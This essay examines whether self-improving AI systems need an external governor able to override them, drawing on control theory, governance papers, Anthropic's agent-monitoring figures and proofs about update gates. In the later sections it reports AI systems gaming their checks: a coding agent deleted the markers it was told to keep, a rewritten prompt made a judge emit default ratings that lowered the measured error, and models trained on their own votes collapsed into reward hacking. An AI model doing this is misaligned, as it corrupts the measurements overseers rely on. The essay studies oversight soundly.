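# Must Advanced AI Have a Governor? Required Override and Context-Dependent Oversight for Systems That Improve

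## What a governor is, and what it could mean to require one

AI governance consists of the rules, institutions and technical mechanisms that people use to direct and restrain AI systems. Much of it assumes that a system stays the same after release, so a developer can test it once and keep relying on the result. But a growing number of systems are improving systems, meaning that their behaviour changes after release through retraining, stored memory, edits to their own code, or work on their successors. Any of these changes can make a system worse. This raises the question of whether an improving system must have a governor, meaning a person, institution or mechanism with the authority and practical ability to override its decisions or changes. To override a decision or update is to block, replace, halt or reverse it against what the system would otherwise do. The word "governor" comes from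 machinery, and a mechanical governor illustrates the role.

### The engine governor

In 1788 James Watt fitted a steam engine with a centrifugal governor. Two heavy balls hang from hinged arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

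James Clerk Maxwell gave such devices their classic mathematical treatment in *On Governors* (1868). A simplified case conveys the idea. Let x be the amount by which the speed exceeds its intended value (the set point), J the inertia of the moving parts and L an extra load on the engine. Suppose the governor cuts the driving force in proportion to the excess speed, with strength k. Then

J · dx/dt = −k·x − L

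and the speed settles where the right-hand side is zero, at x = −L/k. Under the heavier load the engine runs slow by L/k for as long as the load lasts. Maxwell called devices of this kind moderators. He kept the name "governor" for those whose correction goes on growing while any error remains, which brings the speed all the way back to the set point.

He also asked whether the engine would settle to a steady speed. A disturbance dies away only if every root of the system's characteristic equation has a negative real part. If one root has a positive real part, the disturbance grows, and the engine may speed up and slow down in ever wider swings. So a governor that measures speed accurately and controls the valve reliably can still make the engine unstable if its corrections are too strong or too late.

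Eighty years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener extended the idea from engines to animals, people and machines in general. He called the new field cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman", and noted that "governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin. His examples all involve feedback, in which the gap between what a thing is doing and what it ought to be doing helps determine what it does next.

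Any governor therefore needs information about the thing it governs, a standard to compare that information with, and the power to act on the difference. In Watt's engine, these are the balls, the set point and the linkage to the valve. An auditor who can read an AI system's logs but can't stop the system has information and a standard, but not the power to act. A company board that has an off switch but gets no reports from the engineers has only the power to act.

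The engine is an easy case in one respect, because an engineer fixed its set point and nothing the engine does can change it. An improving system may be able to change the standard that people hold it to, or the mechanism that would stop it. The argument against letting a system govern itself starts from that difference.

### Oversight, control and power held in reserve

Laws and standards often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the two words and proposed a distinction. Control is meant to prevent failures. It acts before or during operation, at the level of the working system, through means such as a software limit or a person who can stop the machine while it runs. Oversight is meant to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to prevent the next one.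 It happens after the fact, or at the level of policy, or both, and includes audits, accident reports, appeals against automated decisions and liability for harm. Watt's governor is control in this sense, and a boiler inspector's annual visit is oversight.

Their more consequential point is that oversight can prevent a failure only if someone can also control the system. An anomaly detector may alert an engineer within a second, but the alert prevents nothing unless the engineer can intervene. Control, in turn, requires someone either to define in advance what the system may do or to judge what it does in real time. A fuel-injection pump works too fast for human judgement, but engineers can still control it because they can write down every condition that matters. Manheim and Homewood argue that designing controls to limit failures becomes impossible when the context shifts and nobody has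 set bounds on what the system may do.

The division also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. They give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects bad products. The inspector oversees the system's output if the system is the line alone, but is one of its controls if the system includes the inspector. An engineer who tests a new version of a model before release likewise controls the release and oversees the training that came before it. "Governor", as defined above, covers people on both sides of the division, including the person who blocks an update beforehand and the person who reverses it a week later, but excludes the auditor who can do neither.

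The distinction between standing override power and routine review matters more for the dispute over whether AI must have a governor. Standing override power is the permanent ability to intervene, whether or not anybody uses it, while routine review means that a person checks particular decisions or updates as they come. Review can become less frequent without any change to the standing power.

Figures from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, show that an automatic monitor can have the power to block every action while humans review almost none of them. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. The monitor checked every action before execution and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a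 billion decisions, or a little over 20,000 in the month. A separate system later reviewed the agents' activity and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human. These are the company's own figures, and they do not include how many harmful actions the monitor let through, so they are evidence of its reach but not of its reliability.

Routine review also takes time. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, as Business Today reported in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* That includes waiting for instructions and feedback as well as approvals, so review alone takes up less of the time. A company could require fewer approvals, and so shorten the wait, without taking away anyone's power to stop the agents.

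### How AI systems improve

What a governor has to watch depends on what changes when a system improves. The most familiar way to improve a model is retraining, which alters its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model collects or generates training data, selects the best of it and learns from it, while an automated evaluation scores the result and guides the next round. The paper also includes refinement during use, when a model searches among possible answers or corrects its own draft. This refinement leaves the parameters unchanged, so if the system keeps no record of it either, a governor has nothing to undo by rollback, which means restoring an earlier version after a change has gone wrong.

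An agent can also improve by saving notes on past tasks, solutions that worked, and procedures it can reuse. Its behaviour may then drift even though its parameters stay the same, and a test of the underlying model without its memory would not detect the change.

Some systems edit the prompts, tools and program code around the model. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, discuss one called Hyperagents, in which a "meta-agent" rewrites both the agent that does the tasks and the procedure for making such rewrites. They keep the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that can revise their own means of improvement, and they give it a formal definition. A learning system A turns experience E into a policy h:

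h = A(B, E)

Here B is the inductive bias, the preferences used to choose among policies that fit the same experience. In conventional machine learning, the designers typically fix B and the system learns h. A recursively self-improving system also revises both B and U, the function that updates B.

Pu and colleagues break each round of improvement into four steps: diagnosing a limitation, proposing a revision, evaluating it and putting it into effect. The update gate, which accepts or rejects a proposed change, belongs between the last two steps. The write perimeter is everything the system can modify, including parts of itself. If the gate lies inside this perimeter, one round of improvement can remove or weaken the check on the next.

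The two groups disagree about whether a self-improving system can depend on human approval. Yang and colleagues require the learning loop to be "fully automated once deployed", so a system that waits for a person to approve every update does not count as self-improving, although one with an unused stop button might. Pu and colleagues allow human approval to remain part of the process. Anyone making a claim about whether self-improvement must exclude people should say which definition they are using.

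The last route is through successor models, where the AI system does part of the work of building its replacement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research. In September 2026 the company published a measure of how much of this work Claude does, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Mint, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (close collaboration) or above, and none was at AL5.

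"Leads" is a strong word for work that a person still supervises, and the method also calls for caution. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Claude was in effect grading its own work, and any bias common to both models would affect the 26% figure.

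Newer evidence on the speed of progress, rather than the share of the work, comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The nonprofit evaluator spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. He also reports METR's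 tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

On 10 November Anthropic went further, stating in a securities filing that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI research help that doubles the pace of progress, fitting two years of progress into one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

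Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in *When AI Builds AI* that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The figures show that AI systems now do a substantial part of the work on their successors under human supervision, but they aren't reliable enough to predict how long that supervision will remain close.

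### Three ways to require a governor

People who say that AI must have a governor can mean different things by "must". They may mean that a governor is required by definition, because the word "governance" does not apply without one. They may mean that it is required by construction, because the system cannot run without one. Or they may mean that it is required by law, with a penalty if it is missing.

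Suppose a developer's release software installs a new version of a model only if the version carries a digital signature, and a safety officer outside the development team holds the only key. No version can be released without the officer, so the requirement holds by construction, provided the model cannot alter the signature check. But if no law demands this arrangement, the company can later remove the check without penalty. Now suppose the law does require an officer with the power to stop a release, but the software has no signature check. The company faces a fine if it has no such officer, yet the software can still install a new version without the officer's approval, for example while the officer is asleep.

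In the definitional sense, a governor is required because a company is not governing its model unless an officer can override the model. This definition may be right, but it does not prevent a company without such an officer from releasing its model. If it is right, though, the company should not tell the public that the model is under governance.

### The two positions

On one view, nobody governs an AI system unless someone outside it can override it. The test case is a system that revises itself, which must judge each revision with the abilities it has. A bad revision may damage those abilities, so the means of noticing and undoing the damage must lie outside the system. A good record does not remove this need, because it belongs to the version before the update. Under this view, human review can be very sparse, or even absent for long periods, as long as the power to block, halt or reverse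 remains in place and works.

The rival view treats oversight as a design choice. A keyboard app that learns its owner's vocabulary and a system that retrains the software running a power grid both improve, but a rule that fits one will be wasteful or inadequate for the other. A governor can also block a sound update, step in too late, or become the weak point that an attacker takes over. On this view, how much power to intervene there should be, who should hold it and how often they should check the system depend on the stakes, the system's reliability and the setting in which it works. Someone who holds this view may want a very strong governor for the power grid, but denies that every AI system needs a governor to count as governed.

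## Whether a system can govern itself

The view that AI must have a governor depends on the claim that a system cannot govern itself. Sawaf (2026) defends that claim most directly in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, a preprint submitted to the journal *AI and Ethics* and still under peer review in May 2026. He argues against reflexive governance, in which the governed party also does the governing. He thinks most AI governance today has this form and that better rules or better engineering cannot repair it.

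### Sawaf's argument

Sawaf begins by defining governance as the exercise of authority, oversight and accountability. He says "to govern" describes a relation between two parties, so if the same party fills both roles, there is no governance.

Many activities still count when something does them to itself. A self-driving car still carries its passengers, and a selfie is still a photograph, so an obvious objection is that a system could govern itself too. Sawaf answers that governing is like refereeing, licensing, auditing and adjudication, which all produce a judgement whose authority must come from outside the party being judged. A driver who issues his own licence is unlicensed, and a match in which a football team rules on its own fouls has no referee, even if the rulings are fair.

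He then argues that present AI governance is reflexive in this sense. Developers filter a model's output and train it to follow written principles. They also set the danger thresholds in their own safety policies and run the tests against those thresholds. Regulators are external, but in his view they learn what happens inside a model only through the developer's reports. He also considers a proposal by Fryer to offer companies a menu of regulatory burdens, designed so that a company's best choice reveals how risky the company is. Sawaf objects that a company can refuse the whole menu and cannot disclose a fault it has not noticed. In all these cases, governance works only while the developer cooperates.

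Sawaf concludes that the judging function must be structurally separate from the system it judges. His second reason, which does not depend on the word "governance", is that a system that assesses itself cannot determine whether its assessment is sound, because if the system drifts, the assessment drifts with it. He allows that self-assessment can still work if the evaluator is trivially independent of what it measures, as a thermostat is of the room, or if the evaluator and the system fail for unrelated reasons.

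To meet the requirement, *Must Advanced AI Have a Governor?* proposes a "judgment layer" between the AI system and its user interface. The layer receives every prompt before the system does, and every response or action before it takes effect, so it can block either. Someone other than the system's operator must build, host and maintain the layer, and it must answer to a body other than the operator. Governments write its rules, and outsiders can inspect its decisions. It also has to run continuously at the speed of the system.

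### What the argument proves

The comparison with referees shows at most that governance, by definition, requires a separate governor. It doesn't show that internal checks fail to prevent harm. Players who call their own fouls in a friendly match may still play a clean game. Sawaf grants that training a model on written principles, which he calls safety engineering, measurably reduces harmful output.

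Even the claim about the word "govern" depends on what counts as two parties. Watt's governor was part of the engine but could still govern it, because the rest of the engine could not alter the governor's set point or linkage. One part of a machine can therefore govern the rest, regardless of who owns either part, as long as the rest cannot modify it.

Sawaf also treats a model and its developer as if they were the same party. A model that scores its own answers is judging itself. But if a company's safety staff can halt a model, the model has a separate governor, though the company may not have one. Sawaf's own example is about the company. He cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's safety staff warned about a plan to allow adult content for age-verified users, and that the company went ahead. He presents this only as an illustration, since it rests on one report. If the report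 is accurate, managers overruled staff, which is little evidence about whether a model can check itself.

The argument from shared failure is stronger because it doesn't depend on how we define governing. Suppose a system attempts a harmful action with probability p, and its check misses a harmful action with probability m. Then harm gets through with probability p × m, where m is the miss rate on the harmful actions that this system attempts. A check that misses 1% of harmful actions in a general test may miss nearly all of those that come from a flaw it shares with the system.

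However, an outside body that builds its check on the developer's own base model may inherit the model's blind spots, while a simple filter that the developer's engineers wrote by hand may not. This reasoning therefore supports a check that fails independently of the system, whoever runs it. Moving the check to another organisation addresses a different problem, which is that the developer may have commercial reasons to weaken it.

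Sawaf says that every serious institutional tradition of the last three centuries has rejected self-judgement. He cites the separation of powers, financial audit, bank supervision, drug approval and professional licensing, and invokes the legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that no one should judge their own cause. The constitutional lawyer Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. Each US Supreme Court justice decides whether to step aside from a case, and nobody can review the decision. Many legislatures set their own members' pay. Federal agencies commonly make rules, prosecute violations and decide the resulting cases.

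Vermeule thinks such arrangements are sometimes unavoidable, because no impartial body exists, and sometimes avoidable but worth keeping, because an impartial judge would cost too much, know too little or weaken an institution's independence. Weighing impartiality against these drawbacks is hard for AI, because the developer usually knows most about its model and also gains most from releasing it. Sawaf's precedents are evidence that societies often accept the drawbacks of separation when the stakes are high, but they don't establish that every AI system needs it.

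Sawaf's premise about cooperation also fails to distinguish requests from laws. He points out that no developer paused when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in 2023 for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. But that call was an open letter that carried no penalty. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) counts a rule as successfully enforced when breaking it is less attractive than following it. A developer facing a large enough fine for false reports still supplies the information, but it is no longer free to stop. Sawaf is right, however, that no fine can make a developer report a fault it has missed.

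The argument does not require the governor to be human. Governing requires two parties, and the check requires their failures to be independent. A machine could meet both conditions. Sawaf's layer is itself a machine, and people write its rules and inspect its record.

A case for human override also needs a premise about authority. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses the principle from political philosophy that superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone the right to rule. Even an AI that made better policy than any parliament would need another source of authority. He therefore requires that identifiable human institutions hold the power to override or dissolve a governing AI, and that they be able to use that power with the abilities they have.

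Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, similarly calls for every agent to have an identifiable owner with effective power to shut it down. Dias Ferreira distinguishes this owner, who keeps the agent running, from someone who gives it a mandate to act on their behalf. A customer who revokes a mandate ends the agent's right to act, but the agent may keep running until the vendor that owns it switches it off. The owner may be the company that built the agent. Such an owner meets the definition of a governor used here, but Sawaf would reject the arrangement as reflexive.

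### The all-or-nothing test

Sawaf judges existing arrangements by what he calls the cross-spectrum test and finds that they all fail. The test covers a continuous range of threats, from contained harms, such as a user believing a false answer, through deliberate misuse, including large-scale disinformation and the hijacking of a model, to AI agents that take consequential actions no person has approved. To pass, an arrangement must be adequate at every point on this range at once.

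The scoring guarantees that result because the test requires each safeguard to do the whole job alone. Seat belts are worth having even though they don't prevent collisions. Output filters, access controls and legal penalties might together cover a range that none of them covers alone. Sawaf says that combinations fail too, but his reason is that all of them rely on the developer's cooperation. In that case the argument depends on the premise about cooperation, and the test adds nothing to it.

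His own proposal also has trouble meeting the test. He leaves out models that people run locally or in isolated environments, assigning them to "software distribution and terms of use". But he gives a hijacked model as an example of misuse, and a thief who copies a model can run it on private machines, beyond the layer's reach. The layer, too, depends on developers' cooperation until a law requires them to route their traffic through it.

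Another difficulty is the layer's position between system and user. Sawaf faults regulators for seeing a system's outputs but not the processes that produce them, yet the layer would also see only inputs and outputs, though early enough to block them. It could catch an improving system's bad behaviour after a harmful update, but it would not act as an update gate, because retraining and edits to stored memory need not pass through the channel it monitors. Sawaf leaves the technical design to a companion paper and the choice of who should run the layer to later work, so there is no evidence yet of how well one would perform.

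Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, shares much of Sawaf's diagnosis but scores arrangements by degree. He uses "self-referential opacity" to mean that the governed party designs, runs and interprets its own governance. Publishing more information does not fix this, since no outside body exists to act on it. He used pass-or-fail scoring in his companion paper on AI rule, but switches here to four grades (strong, adequate, strained and failing) because real institutions partly succeed. He applies these grades to six arrangements on six criteria.

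One criterion is whether anyone can correct, constrain or halt the system. The US Food and Drug Administration rates strong because it can order recalls of medical devices that use AI. The UK's AI Security Institute rates failing because it cannot make a developer change a model or delay a release. The developers' voluntary commitments rate strained, slightly better than failing, because developers can at least correct their own systems.

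That last rating is debatable. Rost's question is about external mechanisms, and he concedes that a reviewer could mark the commitments as failing. He is also the only rater, and he warns that six cases cannot separate the effect of weak institutions from the effect of a wide capability gap (the difference in ability between a system and whoever oversees it). But the comparison between the institute and the developers does not depend on his ratings. The developers can stop their systems but are not separate from them, whereas the institute is separate from the systems it tests but, like an auditor who can only read logs, cannot stop them.

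### Building the rules into the system

Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked in financial technology, put the opposing case in a 2025 essay in *Communications of the ACM*, "We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves." His team ran a messaging platform that delivered two million confirmations, regulatory notices and compliance alerts per second across 47 markets. Every new algorithm set off weeks of legal review, and European requirements once halted the whole operation for several weeks. He describes the same mismatch between fast systems and slow human review in other settings, such as fraud systems that flag a threat in milliseconds and then wait days for a person to approve the response.

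Chandel's remedy is "autonomic governance", in which software enforces policy inside the system as it runs. A new algorithm goes live only if cryptographic checks confirm that it meets the rules of each jurisdiction. Software quarantines a suspicious payment at once, and a trading program suspends a market when it detects signs of manipulation. He adds logs of every decision, kill switches and routes to human review. He reports that such systems have processed billions in value more reliably than manual review did, but he gives no error rates, so readers cannot check the comparison.

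A reader's comment below the essay objects, much as Sawaf does, that governance requires a separation of powers and that Chandel has merged the governor with the governed. The commenter likens the proposal to letting corporations write and enforce their own laws. Chandel replies that he does not want AI to govern itself, which gives up much of what his title claims. In his view, people should write the rules, and the software should be unable to break them and should stop and call a person when a case is complex or the stakes are high. He limits the proposal to routine compliance work and excludes criminal justice and medical coverage.

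After that reply, Chandel and Sawaf disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want an automatic check that runs at machine speed under human-written rules. They differ over whether the operator may run the check. Chandel's version becomes reflexive if the system can loosen its own standard, and some of his features come close to that. He wants the system to interpret changing policies and adjust its governance strategy to market conditions, within preset limits. If those limits lie inside the write perimeter, a system that can edit its own code can remove them and the kill switch.

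*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a middle course in which the company runs the check on its own system. Its board decides how much autonomy to allow for each kind of task and what trips the circuit breaker, and its engineers operate these controls. Regulators, auditors and affected people can demand the records. The arrangement counts as accountability only if they have that access; otherwise it is an internal control. The records can show outsiders that the board set a threshold too loosely, but the response to an emergency still depends entirely on the company.

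### Who governs the governor

Sawaf's layer and Chandel's embedded rules both rely on a machine to govern, and that machine can also go wrong. *The Autonomous Governor*, an essay in the newsletter Architecting Autonomy, describes the resulting regress. Suppose a governing system starts proposing changes to its own powers. A second governor could approve or reject the proposals. But if judging them takes complex reasoning, the second governor raises the same worry as the first, and so would a third.

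Hurwicz discusses the human version of this problem, which he takes from the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards. Guards are in limited supply, so enforcement would be impossible if every guard needed another guard. But he thinks people enforce many rules reasonably well, partly because some rules need no guard. For example, spikes at the exit of a car park slash the tyres of anyone who drives out the wrong way, even with nobody on duty.

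A fixed rule of this kind is one way to end the regress. Computer security has long used the idea of a reference monitor, a component that checks every action, cannot be altered by the programs it checks, and is small enough for people to prove correct. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) develops a version for AI, in which every message, database entry or use of a tool must cross a boundary that enforces the policy with mathematical certainty. That certainty covers only enforcement, so the boundary would enforce a bad policy just as reliably as a good one.

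This limitation is worse for systems that improve, because a rule that suited one version may not suit the next. The FDA has a partial answer for medical devices that change after approval. Its Predetermined Change Control Plan specifies in advance which changes are acceptable and which conditions send the device back to people for a new review. Rost considers this the most transferable mechanism in his sample, though he expects it to stop working once a system can game the boundaries.

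Another option is to replace the chain of governors with several bodies that check one another. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes this for consequential actions. The agent declares what it intends to do, and several independent parties attest with cryptographic signatures that the conditions for the action are met. A fixed policy determines whether those attestations suffice, and a tamper-evident log records the outcome. Nobody has to understand the agent's reasoning. For finance, *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) proposes a combination of controls inside the firm, AI agents that regulators run across many firms, and independent auditors.

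How much protection several oversight bodies give depends on whether they make different mistakes. If three checkers can each block an action, and each independently misses 10% of harmful ones, only 0.1% of harmful actions get past all three. But if 5% of harmful actions exploit a flaw that all three share, at least 5% get through, and a fourth checker with the same flaw wouldn't stop them. Extra checkers also block more good actions. If each independently rejects 5% of sound updates, the three together reject about 14%. Vermeule makes a similar point about institutions, comparing a constitution with several final authorities to several foxes in charge of several henhouses. Such a constitution is better than one with a single final authority only if the authorities restrain each other.

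The remaining option is to stop at a person or a human institution. The other two options also depend partly on people, since someone has to write the fixed rule or decide which actions need several signatures. People can end the regress, but not because they are more reliable than machines. Vermeule quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who points out that unless appeals go on forever, somebody's decision must be final, and whoever makes it is judging whether their own view is acceptable. A parliament that wrote the rules for Sawaf's judgment layer would be in that position. Sawaf's objection to self-judgment, applied without exception, would therefore rule out every final authority, human or machine.

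Hurwicz relies in part on people he calls "intervenors", whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to restrain the guards below them. He thinks that intervenors may be rare, but that well-functioning societies try to choose them as judges and rulers. He adds that elective office helps even where there are none. Voters don't need to know how an AI system works to remove a legislator who sets bad rules for it.

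## How self-improvement fails, and what automatic checks cannot guarantee

An update can raise an AI system's score and still make the system worse. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case from his engineering work. One language model rated the quality of software from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the first one's instructions to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The first model then returned prose without ratings, so the test software recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. A rating of 3 was closer to the reference average than the model's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the update gate accepted the change.

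An improvement fails when the measured score rises or holds steady while the thing people wanted gets worse. The system itself often proposes such changes, and it builds each new proposal on the last version that the gate accepted.

The gate can make two kinds of mistake. It can approve a change that is no improvement, or reject one that is. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any automatic gate can avoid both. They write J(p) for the true quality of a program p, which may be impossible to compute, and V(p, q) = 1 when the gate approves replacing p with q. The gate must always finish and give an answer. It is

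- sound if V(p, q) = 1 only when J(q) > J(p), so that it makes no false approvals;
- complete if V(p, q) = 1 whenever J(q) > J(p), so that it misses no improvements.

Under this strict definition, approving a change that makes no difference also counts as a false approval, although it does no harm.

### A candidate that defeats the gate

Moser and colleagues prove that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for all programs. Their proof uses a simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1, and it scores 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program p stops and outputs 0. Then p scores 0, so any program that scores 1 improves on it.

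For any gate, we can build a candidate q that contains a copy of it. When q runs, it first uses the copy to compute the gate's decision on replacing p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate approves and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

If the gate approves q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate has made a false approval. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate has missed an improvement. The gate must either approve or reject q, so it is wrong in either case. Another gate might judge q correctly, but the same recipe produces a different candidate that the other gate misjudges.

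Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no program can decide every question of this kind about what other programs do, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem comes close to restating it. They add the explicit candidate, which is good if rejected and bad if accepted. They also prove a second theorem about a task that looks easier. The gate only has to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, and it may read the code that generates the list. It still fails, because the generator can put a candidate like q first and fill the rest of the list with copies of the current program.

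These worst-case results show that each gate has a candidate that defeats it, but not how often a gate would fail on ordinary candidates. A normal code change does not contain a copy of the gate, but a proposer can get part of the same effect by learning to predict the gate from its past verdicts or a reviewer's comments.

Making the gate random does not help. Suppose it flips coins and gives the right answer with probability at least two-thirds on every candidate. Since it always finishes, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips on any one candidate. A program without coins could run through all of them and return the more probable verdict. That program would be sound and complete, which the first theorem rules out.

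Hiding the gate from the proposer doesn't restore the guarantee either, because the candidate that defeats the gate exists whether or not anyone can find it, though hiding the gate can make that candidate harder to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports on a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In one experiment, the agent had to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. The software logged a marker whenever a tool ran, and a detector searched the agent's own text for imitations of that marker. One version of the agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone, without solving the problem. A version that made honest progress scored only 1.67. The researchers found that such gaming happened more often when the agent could see the scoring functions. The markers also lay inside the write perimeter, so the agent could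 disable the detector without having to get an imitation marker past it.

### Keeping only one of the guarantees

The theorems rule out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate that rejects every update is sound, and one that accepts every update is complete. Neither is useful, but some sound gates do allow progress.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in *Goedel Machines*. It starts with a formal description of its hardware and software, any available information about its environment, and a utility function that defines its goal. It searches systematically for a proof that rewriting its code will increase utility, and makes the change only after finding one.

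Moser and colleagues show that such a machine must miss infinitely many improvements. On their simple measure, a proof that q is better than p must include a proof that p scores 0. If p runs forever, this means proving that it never stops, and no fixed proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

The proofs also cover only the goal that people wrote down. If the utility function leaves out something they care about, a rewrite can provably increase utility and still fail as an improvement. The gate is not permanent either. According to *2006* (2007), an overview of the history of AI, the machine may destroy its own proof searcher if it first proves that doing so increases utility.

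Engineers can get weaker protection with less work. After the failure with the placeholder, Wahi adopted a design in which a change needs a judging model's approval and must also pass a set of fixed mechanical checks, which the model cannot overrule. A check that the output still contained ratings would have blocked the placeholder. Fixed checks catch only the faults that someone thought to check for. Wahi's evidence for the design comes from ten private test sets, the largest with 100 cases.

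### What bounded tests restore

A gate can have both guarantees if it uses a more limited measure of quality. Suppose it runs each program for at most T steps and counts only the results that arrive in that time. Suppose also that it considers a fixed number of proposals, each of which the generator must produce within a time limit. The gate can then test every proposal and return the first one that beats the current program. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always finishes, returns only proposals that raise the timed score, and always finds one if the proposals include one.

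The trick candidate no longer works against this gate. To compute the gate's verdict on itself, it would have to run the gate. The gate runs programs for up to T steps each, so the candidate would run out of time and score 0.

But both guarantees now concern the timed score, which can rise while true quality falls. Moser and colleagues prove this with a chain of updates. With ten tasks, for example, the original program solves all ten but too slowly to finish any within the time limit, so its true score is 10 and its timed score is 0. Each update then lets the program solve one of the slow tasks in time but makes it fail another.

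| Accepted updates | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and each decision is correct by the gate's own measure. The program has lost half of what it could do, even though no candidate refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate.

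After the fifth update the two scores agree, so an auditor who checked only the final version would conclude that the test was accurate. The auditor would find the loss only by comparing that version with an older one under a longer time limit. If the gate had allowed enough time for the slow tasks from the start, it would have measured a drop from 10 to 9 at the first update and rejected that update.

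Moser and colleagues therefore recommend short tests in each round and occasional longer ones. The longer tests catch only losses that show up within their time limit, and some correct answers may take longer still. Moser and colleagues do not say how fast such losses could build up if the proposer adapted to the schedule of the longer tests.

### Measured cases

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed that when a model graded its own work, its score diverged from the quality of that work. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Training used no answer key and rewarded every solution whose final answer matched the most common one. The method relies on an answer being more likely to be right if the model reaches it repeatedly. To measure real progress, the researchers tested the model on separate competition problems with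 known answers.

They trained the model on 17,398 problems. At first its accuracy rose about as fast as that of a model trained with the correct answers, and it peaked at roughly double its starting level. After 400 to 600 training steps, accuracy began to fall, then collapsed just as the model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. No strategy earns more of this reward, because answers that never vary always match the majority.

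The researchers could avoid the collapse with modest outside help. By setting aside 1% of the problems, about 174, and checking the model's answers against the correct ones, they could tell when to stop training. Training also stayed stable when a frozen copy of the original model supplied the majority answers. This narrows Sawaf's argument that a system's assessment of itself drifts along with the system. The frozen copy shared all the original model's blind spots, but because it could not drift, it was enough to keep training stable in this experiment.

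Other work has found the same collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on its own majority vote reasoned correctly through a problem, then gave the wrong answer, 0, to match the consensus. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested rewards based on majority votes and on the model's own confidence. Under prolonged training, all the models failed except a small one specialised in mathematics, which stayed stable with majority votes but collapsed when its own confidence was the reward.

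The size of the training set seems to matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward gaming. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when such training works. The evidence shows that a self-awarded score can rise while quality collapses, but not that this always happens.

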